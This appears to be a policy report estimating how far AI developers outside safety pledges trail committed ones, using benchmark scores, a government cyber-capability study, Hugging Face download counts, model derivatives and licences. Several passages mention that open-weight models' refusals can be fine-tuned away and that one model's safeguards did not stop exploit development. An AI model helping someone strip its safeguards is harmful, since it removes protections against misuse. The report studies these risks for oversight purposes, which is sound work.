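| 27 January–30 March | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
| 31 March–6 April | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1) | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Kimi K2.5 |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
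| **Average gap** | **8.1** | **8.1** | **8.0** | **8.4** |

The choice of count makes almost no difference. At 14 points a year, the extra 0.3 points under the any-pledge count equal about a week of progress. The difference is small because Moonshot, which appears on none of the lists, had the best uncommitted model for most of the period with its Kimi series. The four-month estimate therefore applies to uncommitted developers almost unchanged.

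DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April but had no score in this edition of the index, so the last row may understate what uncommitted developers could do. In a later edition, Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, at 153.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, at 152.7. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Of the two, only Qwen3.7-Max is uncommitted under the Seoul count, and a study of open-weight models would leave it out because its weights are private.

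Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This serves as a cross-check because nearly all the strong models outside the pledges are Chinese. However, the comparison also includes models from Zhipu and MiniMax, which have signed pledges.

### Scores in late 2026

The table gives scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The GLM and DeepSeek scores come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The Mistral score comes from Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs.

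| Model | Developer | Score | Committed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | all three counts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | all three counts |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | all three counts |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | all three counts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | none |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 | Seoul, any-pledge |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | any-pledge |
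| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | Seoul, any-pledge |

The best committed model scored 12 points higher than the best uncommitted one under every count of the pledges, and this gap again depended on Moonshot. If Moonshot has quietly joined the Chinese commitments since December 2024, the gap would be at least 26 points when any pledge counts and the uncommitted models are limited to those whose weights were already public, because none of those scored above 32.

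Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, one of the committed companies, reached 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If that score is on version 5, the gap grew to 19 points within weeks. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up absent from the Seoul list, released a model around the same time, but it is a low-cost model and unlikely to rival Kimi K3.1 Pro.

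Converting these points into months would require version 5 scores for older models, to show when a committed developer first reached 46, but few exist. On 2 November, Raschka found version 5 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have an Artificial Analysis page. Scores from earlier versions aren't comparable because the tests changed. Still, GPT-6 Astra, at 57, began reaching customers in early September, and Moonshot promised Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, so anyone waiting to download a model at that level waited at least two months.

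An older version of the index, 4.1, gives a full estimate for one model. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2's developer is committed under the Seoul count but not under the published-policy count.

### The lag in hacking ability

The lag in the abilities that safety policies address could be shorter or longer than the lag on general indices. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured one of these abilities, hacking. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require an expert with ten years' experience.

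GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. In the institute's tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The institute also ran the models against simulated networks. Attacking one of them, a corporate network of about 20 machines, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its own time. The institute's overall estimate of a four- to seven-month lag therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. The institute treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks.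 The networks also have no active defenders.

Changing which companies count as committed affects the lag more here than on the general index. Under the Seoul count, Zhipu is committed and DeepSeek is not, so the uncommitted lag is five months on short tasks and more than seven on long attacks. Under the published-policy count, neither company is committed, so the lag is the four to seven months of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Under the any-pledge count, both are committed, so the relevant developer is Moonshot. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

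AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The results don't show how far behind uncommitted developers are in biology, for example. They also don't show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that the institute saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

### What a four-month lag means

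Suppose a committed developer releases a model in January that can, for the first time, break into a certain kind of company network. With a four-month lag, an uncommitted developer has a model that can do the same by about May. Until then, anyone who wants an AI to do this has to get past a committed developer's safeguards. With the strict six-month figure, the uncommitted developer's model arrives in July, and with the longest lag between American and Chinese models, it arrives in March of the following year.

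In the months before attackers have an equivalent, defenders can use the new model to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, and in testing it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reported. The pledges can therefore reduce harm from an ability that will spread anyway, if defenders use the time.

Release dates measure the lag imperfectly. Committed developers sometimes keep their strongest models private, so they may have an ability well before January. Models from uncommitted developers can spread in two steps. While Moonshot runs a model on its own servers, it can block an abusive user, but it can't once it publishes the weights.

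The lag would probably also change if committed developers kept their promise to stop. Every estimate here comes from a period when the leaders kept releasing models, and other developers could train on those models' answers. If the leaders withheld a model, followers would have less help and would probably take longer than four months to match it.

### Why the scores may mislead

Developers can train towards well-known tests, which raises scores more than ability. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train more towards public ones. The true lag may therefore be longer than four months. Consistent with this, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index grew from 3 points to 12 when the index moved to version 5, which has a larger share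 of private tests.

杨 pointed out that version 5 also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so private tests can't account for the whole change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent on a private coding benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's work, while Google's much higher-ranked Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 per cent.

So a developer that is far behind overall can lead in one field, and the reverse also happens. On a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the three best open-weight models scored 34 to 36 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.5. Those three models came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, none of which signed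 at Seoul.

Test scores also don't measure how much work a developer's models can do. Committed developers have far more chips, so they can run many more copies of a model that is only a few months ahead. But uncommitted models can be cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one run against the simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Claude run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an invented figure, 71 runs would give a 76 per cent chance of at least one success. Repetition doesn't help if the model can never complete a necessary step, but where it does help, an attacker may not have to wait for an uncommitted model to match the leaders' scores.

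## Download counts: open-weight models and the rise of Qwen

Most of the strong models outside the pledges are open-weight and Chinese. The main public evidence of their spread is their download counts on Hugging Face. In the most suitable dataset, committed developers account for 34 per cent of language-model downloads under the published-policy count and at least 95 per cent under the any-pledge count. Most of the difference comes from Alibaba's Qwen models.

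### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and the weights alone may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting one model many times, the site counts requests for a single file, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. By default this is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. Every request for that file counts as a download, even if it asks only for details such as the file's size or date, so the total includes requests from programs that are only checking whether their stored copy is current.

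According to Hugging Face's documentation, the public figures also include repeat requests from the same user. Automated software makes many of these. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever the code changes, and each run may request a small model. For example, the tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically fetch OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Some people also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular.

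Download counts can overstate or understate use. A software project that runs its tests 50 times a day and requests a small Qwen model each time would add 18,250 downloads in a year. A bank that downloads DeepSeek-R1 once and runs it on its own servers for a million customers would add one. Cloud companies similarly keep their own copies of popular models. Hugging Face's counts also exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site that offers many of the same models, so they probably understate the Chinese share.

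The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report. That is three-quarters as many as all of Alibaba's Qwen models combined, although all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can't hold a conversation.

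All-time download totals can also fall from one day to the next, as users found for several models in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a July 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum. Hugging Face may have been correcting earlier counts, but outsiders can't tell.

### From Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. It leaves out image generators and models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 because small specialised models can dominate download figures even if they have little effect on the technology. Its data are therefore more useful than site-wide totals for questions about safety pledges.

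Lambert and Brand describe three periods. European models led in downloads after the release of ChatGPT, entirely because of two Mistral models. Meta's Llama 3 gave American developers the lead in 2024. Chinese developers then caught up through DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and passed the American total in late July 2025. The table shows cumulative downloads on two dates and the number added in between.

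| Developers' region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million (29%) | 1,150 million (56%) | 1,053 million (62%) |
| United States | 177 million (52%) | 723 million (36%) | 546 million (32%) |
| Europe | 65 million (19%) | 163 million (8%) | 98 million (6%) |
| **Total** | **339 million** | **2,036 million** | **1,697 million** |

Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese total. It released its first open-weight models in August 2023, according to Alibaba's *Our Approach*, and has since published models in nearly every size. Alibaba's Qwen models passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million cumulative downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million, nearly twice Llama's 476 million. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than double the combined figure for the next eight developers.

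Other Chinese companies began to publish far more. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before.

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as a six-month figure. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, gives it as the cumulative total on all platforms, which fits the other data better. Lambert and Brand's monthly figures imply that Qwen had around 670 million downloads by the end of 2025, and Hugging Face counted another 2.045 billion between January and its summer report in mid-August. The total is about 2.7 billion, which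 leaves roughly 300 million for ModelScope and other sites.

### Why estimates of China's share disagree

Published figures for China's share of Hugging Face downloads range from 17 per cent to well over half. The lowest comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads since June 2020. Hugging Face gave the researchers its full download history, with at most one download counted per user, per model, per day.

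The table compares that study with three others. The last column leaves out every developer that is neither Chinese nor American.

| Source | Downloads counted | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models created August 2024 to August 2025, without same-day repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
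| Public data from the first project | Popular models in their first year, during 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 61% |

The American share and the dates for the spring report come from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, and the public data come from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

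China's share ranges from 17 to 56 per cent across the sources, but its share of the combined Chinese and American total ranges only from 52 to 61 per cent. The sources mostly agree about which country is ahead but differ on how much of the total belongs to neither.

In the study that excludes same-day repeat downloads, unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8 per cent of downloads and online communities for another 23.8 per cent. Many of these individuals and communities repackage other developers' models. LM Studio's community account, which publishes compressed copies of popular models for use on personal computers, alone accounts for 16.4 per cent of downloads. Its downloads don't count as Chinese even when the original model is Chinese. Lambert and Brand mainly track models that developers publish themselves, so a much smaller share of the downloads they count falls outside the three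 regions.

Removing repeat downloads matters because people tend to download a repackaged model once, while automated software requests a company's original files repeatedly. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) explain in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that the public data keep the repeats. In those data, unaffiliated users have 13.9 per cent of downloads, less than half their share in the study. The two versions also cover slightly different periods, so repeats may not explain the whole gap.

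A cumulative total also changes more slowly than the latest figures. China had 56 per cent of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand recorded up to March 2026, but 62 per cent of those from the final year. Totals that include models of any age give great weight to language and image models from before ChatGPT, many of them American, that old software still downloads automatically. Longpre and colleagues therefore count only the downloads from each model's first year. Even so, China has just 6.3 per cent of their total since 2020, because its developers published few popular models in the early years.

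### Coverage under the three counts

Models from American and European developers received 886 million of the 2.04 billion downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, or 43 per cent. Nearly all of these were for models by companies that signed the Seoul commitments, such as Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, so 43 per cent is a first estimate of the share of downloads that the commitments cover.

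That division counts a few developers as committed that didn't sign at Seoul. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, had about 15 million downloads, and Snowflake and AI21 Labs had perhaps 2 million between them. Hugging Face, which also publishes models, can have had at most 39 million, because Europe's total was 163 million and Mistral already had 124 million in January 2026. Removing all four developers lowers the committed total to 830 million, or 41 per cent.

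Two Chinese companies, Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, should be counted as committed. Lambert and Brand don't give their cumulative downloads, which can't be large. Subtracting Qwen's 942 million and DeepSeek's 128 million from the Chinese total leaves 80 million for the other eleven Chinese developers on the list, which also include Moonshot, Tencent and Baidu. If Zhipu and MiniMax had all 80 million and Hugging Face had none, coverage would be 47 per cent. The errors in the first estimate roughly cancel, so 43 per cent remains a fair central figure.

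| Count | Committed downloads | Share of 2.04 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Published-policy | 697 million | 34% |
| Seoul | 830–949 million | 41–47% |
| Seoul, plus Alibaba | 1,772–1,891 million | 87–93% |
| Any-pledge | 1,939–2,019 million | 95–99% |

The published-policy count excludes Mistral, IBM and the Chinese developers. The any-pledge count includes Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call, and DeepSeek, which adds about 6 points.

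Alibaba's signature on the Chinese industry commitments adds 46 points by itself, roughly doubling coverage. In the chip data, adding every legally acquired chip in China raised coverage by at most 10 points. The result for downloads therefore depends on whether the reader thinks the Chinese commitments should count. Those commitments contain no danger thresholds and no promise to stop, so 43 per cent, the figure without them, is more informative about catastrophic risks.

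That figure has fallen quickly from March 2025, when American and European developers had 71 per cent of downloads. No company has joined the Seoul list since February 2025, so the drop to 43 per cent came entirely from changes in which models people and programs downloaded. Coverage has probably fallen further since. According to Hugging Face's summer report, Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta 227 million, together less than a third of Qwen's 2.045 billion.

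Lambert and Brand's description of their method gives a total of over 3 billion downloads, but their figures for the three regions add up to only 2.04 billion. They don't explain the gap, but it probably arose because they removed unusual spikes from the older data, while the larger figure may include them. If the true total is 3 billion, the missing downloads could put coverage anywhere from 30 to 62 per cent. They removed spikes only from data before July 2025, when Llama and Mistral had a larger share than they do now, so if that explains the gap, true coverage is more likely to be above 43 per cent than below it.

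The Alibaba effect also shrinks when the total includes more models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports a snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026, in which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1 per cent of the total. That puts the total at about 2.8 billion. The snapshot appears to cover roughly a month, since the same model averaged 221 million downloads a month that year. Qwen averaged about 290 million a month, so its share of downloads across the whole site is nearer 10 per cent than 46.

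When same-day repeat downloads are excluded, Qwen's share of downloads of recent models was only 4.6 per cent, behind DeepSeek's 9.6 per cent. The Seoul signatories' share of these downloads can't have exceeded about 20 per cent, even if every American developer had signed. Adding Alibaba and DeepSeek would raise that maximum to about 35 per cent. More than half of the downloads were of models published by individuals and communities that are on none of the lists, although many of those models were derived from a signatory's.

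The best denominator would combine Lambert and Brand's list of language models with download counts that exclude repeat requests. Hugging Face has the records needed to produce it and has already shared similar records with researchers. Until it produces that denominator, the 43 per cent figure is a share of requests for language-model files, many of which come from software.

### Small models make up most of the total

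Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. They cost little to run, and many fit on an ordinary laptop. They are also far from the frontier, which now includes models with over a trillion parameters. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so strictly speaking they don't cover most of the downloads in the 43 per cent.

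Lambert and Brand also list the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes, with their downloads up to 23 May 2026. The table adds up those downloads by developer.

| Parameters | Downloads of the top ten | Seoul signatories | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 299 million | 29% | 62% | 0% |
| 1–5 billion | 844 million | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| 7–9 billion | 650 million | 55% | 45% | 0% |
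| 10–50 billion | 276 million | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| 50–100 billion | 87 million | 55% | 32% | 5% |
| 100–250 billion | 78 million | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Over 250 billion | 119 million | 27% | 3% | 60% |

Alibaba's share of top-ten downloads falls from 81 per cent among models of 1 to 5 billion parameters to 3 per cent among the largest. Coverage of the largest models depends on whether DeepSeek, which signed the same Chinese commitments as Alibaba, is counted. Moonshot, which is on none of the lists, has another 10 per cent of top-ten downloads in that class. Across all models in the largest class, DeepSeek's share was 47 per cent in March.

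The ten largest models together had fewer downloads than a single 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had 207 million. A developer that publishes only very large models therefore barely shows up in total download counts. The AI Wire reports that Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, and their models are among the closest to the leading American models on tests.

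Chinese developers now publish the largest open-weight models in most months. theCUBE Research reports that the largest Chinese release of each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Alibaba joined them in August by releasing the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba had previously published only its smaller models, and that the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text. The release brings Alibaba closer to the kind of model the Seoul commitments address, but it would barely change the company's share of downloads.

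Size is only a rough guide to capability. The list of the largest models includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model in 2024 that is now far behind. Small models can write spam or fraudulent messages, so the full count is more relevant to those harms than the bottom row of the table.

### Adjusting for size and age

Raw counts favour small models, which are easy to run, and old ones, which have had longer to accumulate downloads. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to correct for both:

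RAM = a model's downloads t days after release ÷ the tenth-highest total in its size class at the same age

A score above 1 means that the model would be in the top ten for its size at that age. Lambert and Brand calculate the score at seven points between 7 and 365 days after release. They divide by the tenth-highest total rather than the average because a single hugely popular model can raise the average of its size class about tenfold.

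GLM-5, a very large model from Zhipu, and DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model, had almost the same number of downloads after 30 days (4.4 million and 4.3 million). The tenth-highest 30-day total was about 218,000 for models above 250 billion parameters and 500,000 for models of 1 to 5 billion. Dividing each model's downloads by the total for its size group gives a score of 20.2 for GLM-5 and 8.6 for DeepSeek OCR.

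| Model | Developer | Size class | Downloads after 30 days | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | over 250 billion | 4.4 million | 20.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 100–250 billion | 3.1 million | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 100–250 billion | 2.7 million | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | over 250 billion | 2.2 million | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek OCR | DeepSeek | 1–5 billion | 4.3 million | 8.6 |
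| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | over 250 billion | 1.4 million | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 1–5 billion | 2.4 million | 4.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | Zhipu | over 250 billion | 144,000 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | over 250 billion | 114,000 | 0.5 |

Three Seoul signatories, Zhipu, Nvidia and OpenAI, have the highest scores in this selection. Lambert and Brand conclude that American models stay popular for their size long after release. OpenAI's model supports this: it still scored 20.3 after 180 days, while Zhipu's GLM-5 had dropped to 7.4 by day 90. Most people who count raw downloads would miss this, because the versions of Qwen3-0.6B and other small Qwen models together have far more downloads than everything OpenAI and Nvidia publish.

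RAM can't replace the coverage figure, however, because it scores each model relative to a rival, and those scores don't add up to a total that could be divided into shares. A model's score also depends on how crowded its size class is. Few developers publish models above 250 billion parameters, so a model needs fewer downloads to reach the top ten there.

The metric also has the faults of the download counts it is based on. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads 90 days after release and scored 0.6, although DeepSeek's models together handled more traffic on OpenRouter in January 2026 than any other developer's open models. By 23 May, less than 180 days after release, V3.2 had 16 million downloads. That jump could have come from thousands of new users or from a few companies whose servers request config.json every time they restart.

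## Fine-tuned derivatives: whether a pledge follows the model

When someone compresses or further trains a Llama model and uploads the result, the new model is no longer only Meta's work. Meta signed the Seoul commitments, but the uploader almost certainly did not. Whether such models count as covered affects any coverage figure based on downloads, because many downloads are of models repackaged by someone other than the original developer.

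### Kinds of derivative

A derivative starts from the weights of an existing model, so a model that borrows only another's design or code does not count. Longpre and colleagues used this test to trace which models descend from others.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods of deriving one model from another. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights. An adapter has a similar effect but adds a small set of weights and leaves most of the original weights fixed, so it only works alongside the base model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them.

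Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. The compressed copy usually behaves much like the original.

Distilled models are the hardest to classify, because a model can learn from another's answers without inheriting any of its weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 had generated. Each therefore got its weights from one company and much of its reasoning from another. Luong's table lists Llama and Qwen as the basis of R1, but only the smaller models descend from them.

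### How Hugging Face records parentage

Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a documentation page with a field called base_model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can enter the model's parent in this field, or several parents for a merge. The site then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, and the uploader can correct the result. The site has no category for distillation, so the field can link DeepSeek's distilled Llama to Llama but can't identify R1 as its teacher.

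Uploaders don't have to fill in the base model field, and even large companies sometimes leave it empty. In *add base model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed the missing entry for an IBM model so that the site could show its family tree. davanstrien did the same for an Nvidia model in *Add base model metadata*. Both IBM and Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments.

Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models that were on the site in January 2025. More than half of the entries for licence and modification method were empty, so the researchers trained software to predict the missing ones from each model's tags and settings file. With the predictions added, the number of chains of modification they could trace between models rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common method. Most of these chains therefore depend partly on predictions, which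 can be wrong.

Some fine-tuned models are several generations removed from the original. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the relationships among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. If one uploader leaves the parent-model field empty, every later model in that chain loses its recorded link to IBM.

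Researchers have also tried to reconstruct family trees without relying on uploaders. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model is available and has exactly one parent. Neither assumption reliably holds on Hugging Face, where merges have several parents and people delete models or never publish them. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff, or sells access to it through an API, may not upload it.

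### How many derivatives there are

Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Alibaba's Qwen models account for nearly all of that gain, having risen from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The share of European models, mostly Mistral's, fell from a peak of 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

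Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, so that month was probably unusually good for the company. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 to March 2026 as 40 per cent or more and growing slowly, so 69 per cent may be higher than is now normal.

Their method leaves out many derivatives. They count a model only if its listed parent is one of the roughly 1,500 models they track and it has more than five downloads. They also exclude copies converted to run on personal computers, which are especially common for small, popular models. Their figures therefore mostly measure which models people choose to adapt.

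Hugging Face publishes larger totals. Constellation Research, quoting the site's summer report, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's in August 2026. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day from January through July.

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, Fortune (2026) reported. In March, Hugging Face counted over 113,000, or over 200,000 when it included every model that tagged Qwen. A broader definition of a derivative may explain much of the difference.

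Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report. Many of its models come from Alibaba's Qwen. If people who adapt an Unsloth copy of a Qwen model name Unsloth as the parent, their models will be listed under Unsloth instead of Alibaba in a count of direct descendants. Models derived from Llama through Unsloth could lose their link to Meta in the same way.

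All these totals count heavily used and unused models equally. According to The AI Wire, 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Derivative counts are good evidence of which models programmers like to build on, but poor evidence of how much AI use depends on those models.

### American products built on Chinese models

American companies also build on Chinese models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Composer, the programming model from the American company Cursor, is a fine-tune of a large Chinese model. In March 2026, Cursor acknowledged that the next version, Composer 2, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

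Composer runs inside Cursor's own software, so neither download counts nor the base_model field shows which model it was built from, and its use may be counted as use of an American product. Moonshot is not on any list of signatories, and Cursor had signed nothing under its own name when it released Composer 2. The model was therefore uncommitted at release, whether its status follows Moonshot's or Cursor's.

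The AI Wire reports that most American models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 started from Chinese models, as Cursor's did. Interconnects explains that models of this size are crucial for start-ups that want a strong model for their own product, and that Chinese open models have scored highest on most tests for over a year.

Classifying these models by the publisher's nationality would count them as American. Whether the Seoul commitments cover any of them depends on who adapted it and how derivatives are treated.

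### What the pledges promise about modified models

The Seoul commitments do not mention fine-tuning, derivatives or open weights. Signatories promise to manage the risks of "their" frontier models, and should consider "foreseeable use and misuse" when they assess those risks. Anyone who publishes a model's weights can foresee that other people will modify it, so the text can reasonably be read as requiring signatories to consider modification before release. But it does not require them to monitor what happens to the model afterwards. Its only specific reference to weights is a request that companies secure unreleased ones.

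Companies' own policies also address modification at the release stage. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, staff prepare the test version of a model to reflect the tools an attacker could add to it, and they judge the risk in light of how Meta plans to release it. The commitments cover Meta's decision to release a model, not the models other people later make from it.

When OpenAI published its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it acknowledged that attackers might fine-tune them to bypass refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. Before release, it therefore fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous uses itself and tested the result.

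Nvidia says in its policy that if a model has frontier capabilities, the company will restrict customers' freedom to fine-tune it on Nvidia's customisation service without safeguards. This gives Nvidia some control over derivatives made on that service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can modify them elsewhere.

In the Chinese industry commitments, the promise about open-source releases also concerns the original developer's conduct and does not bind a hobbyist who modifies a Qwen model.

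### What licences require

Unlike voluntary pledges, licences can bind the people who modify a model. Meta's Llama licences require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the licence, and users must follow a policy that bans uses such as weapons development. Google imposed similar terms on its Gemma models, including a requirement, quoted by Laufer and colleagues, to give every recipient of "Gemma or Model Derivatives" a copy of the agreement. Google's terms also count models distilled from Gemma's output as derivatives, which is broader than the weight-based definition that researchers use.

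Under Nvidia's standard open model licence in 2025, anyone who disabled a model's safeguards without replacing them with similar ones lost the right to use the model. Alibaba releases many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and OpenAI used it for GPT-OSS. Apache 2.0 lets people modify and redistribute a model with few conditions and does not list forbidden uses.

Enforcement appears to be weak. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones, and when the Gemma licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence. Some changes could be lawful, since a developer can relicense its own model and some licences permit new terms. But a modifier who replaces Google's terms with Apache 2.0 removes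 the restrictions that Google asked everyone to pass on.

Ajibode and colleagues found incompatible terms in 34.8 per cent of the distinct licence sequences in their data, and in 36.8 per cent after they filled the gaps with predictions. These are shares of distinct sequences, not of models, so they don't mean that a third of derivatives break a licence.

Users of derivatives also get less information about risks. Laufer and colleagues found that, on average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A warning that Meta or Google put in the original model card could easily disappear after one or two modifications.

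### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models use compute to determine who is responsible for a modified model under European law. A person or company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification and include documenting the changes and the new training data.

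Training Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the line for that model is 2.8 × 10^23. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens would take:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is 0.005 per cent of the original compute. To reach the one-third threshold, the modifier would need about 667 billion tokens, a third of the text Meta used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tunes, adapters, merges and compressed copies are therefore far below the threshold, and the Commission expected few modifications to cross it when it wrote the rule.

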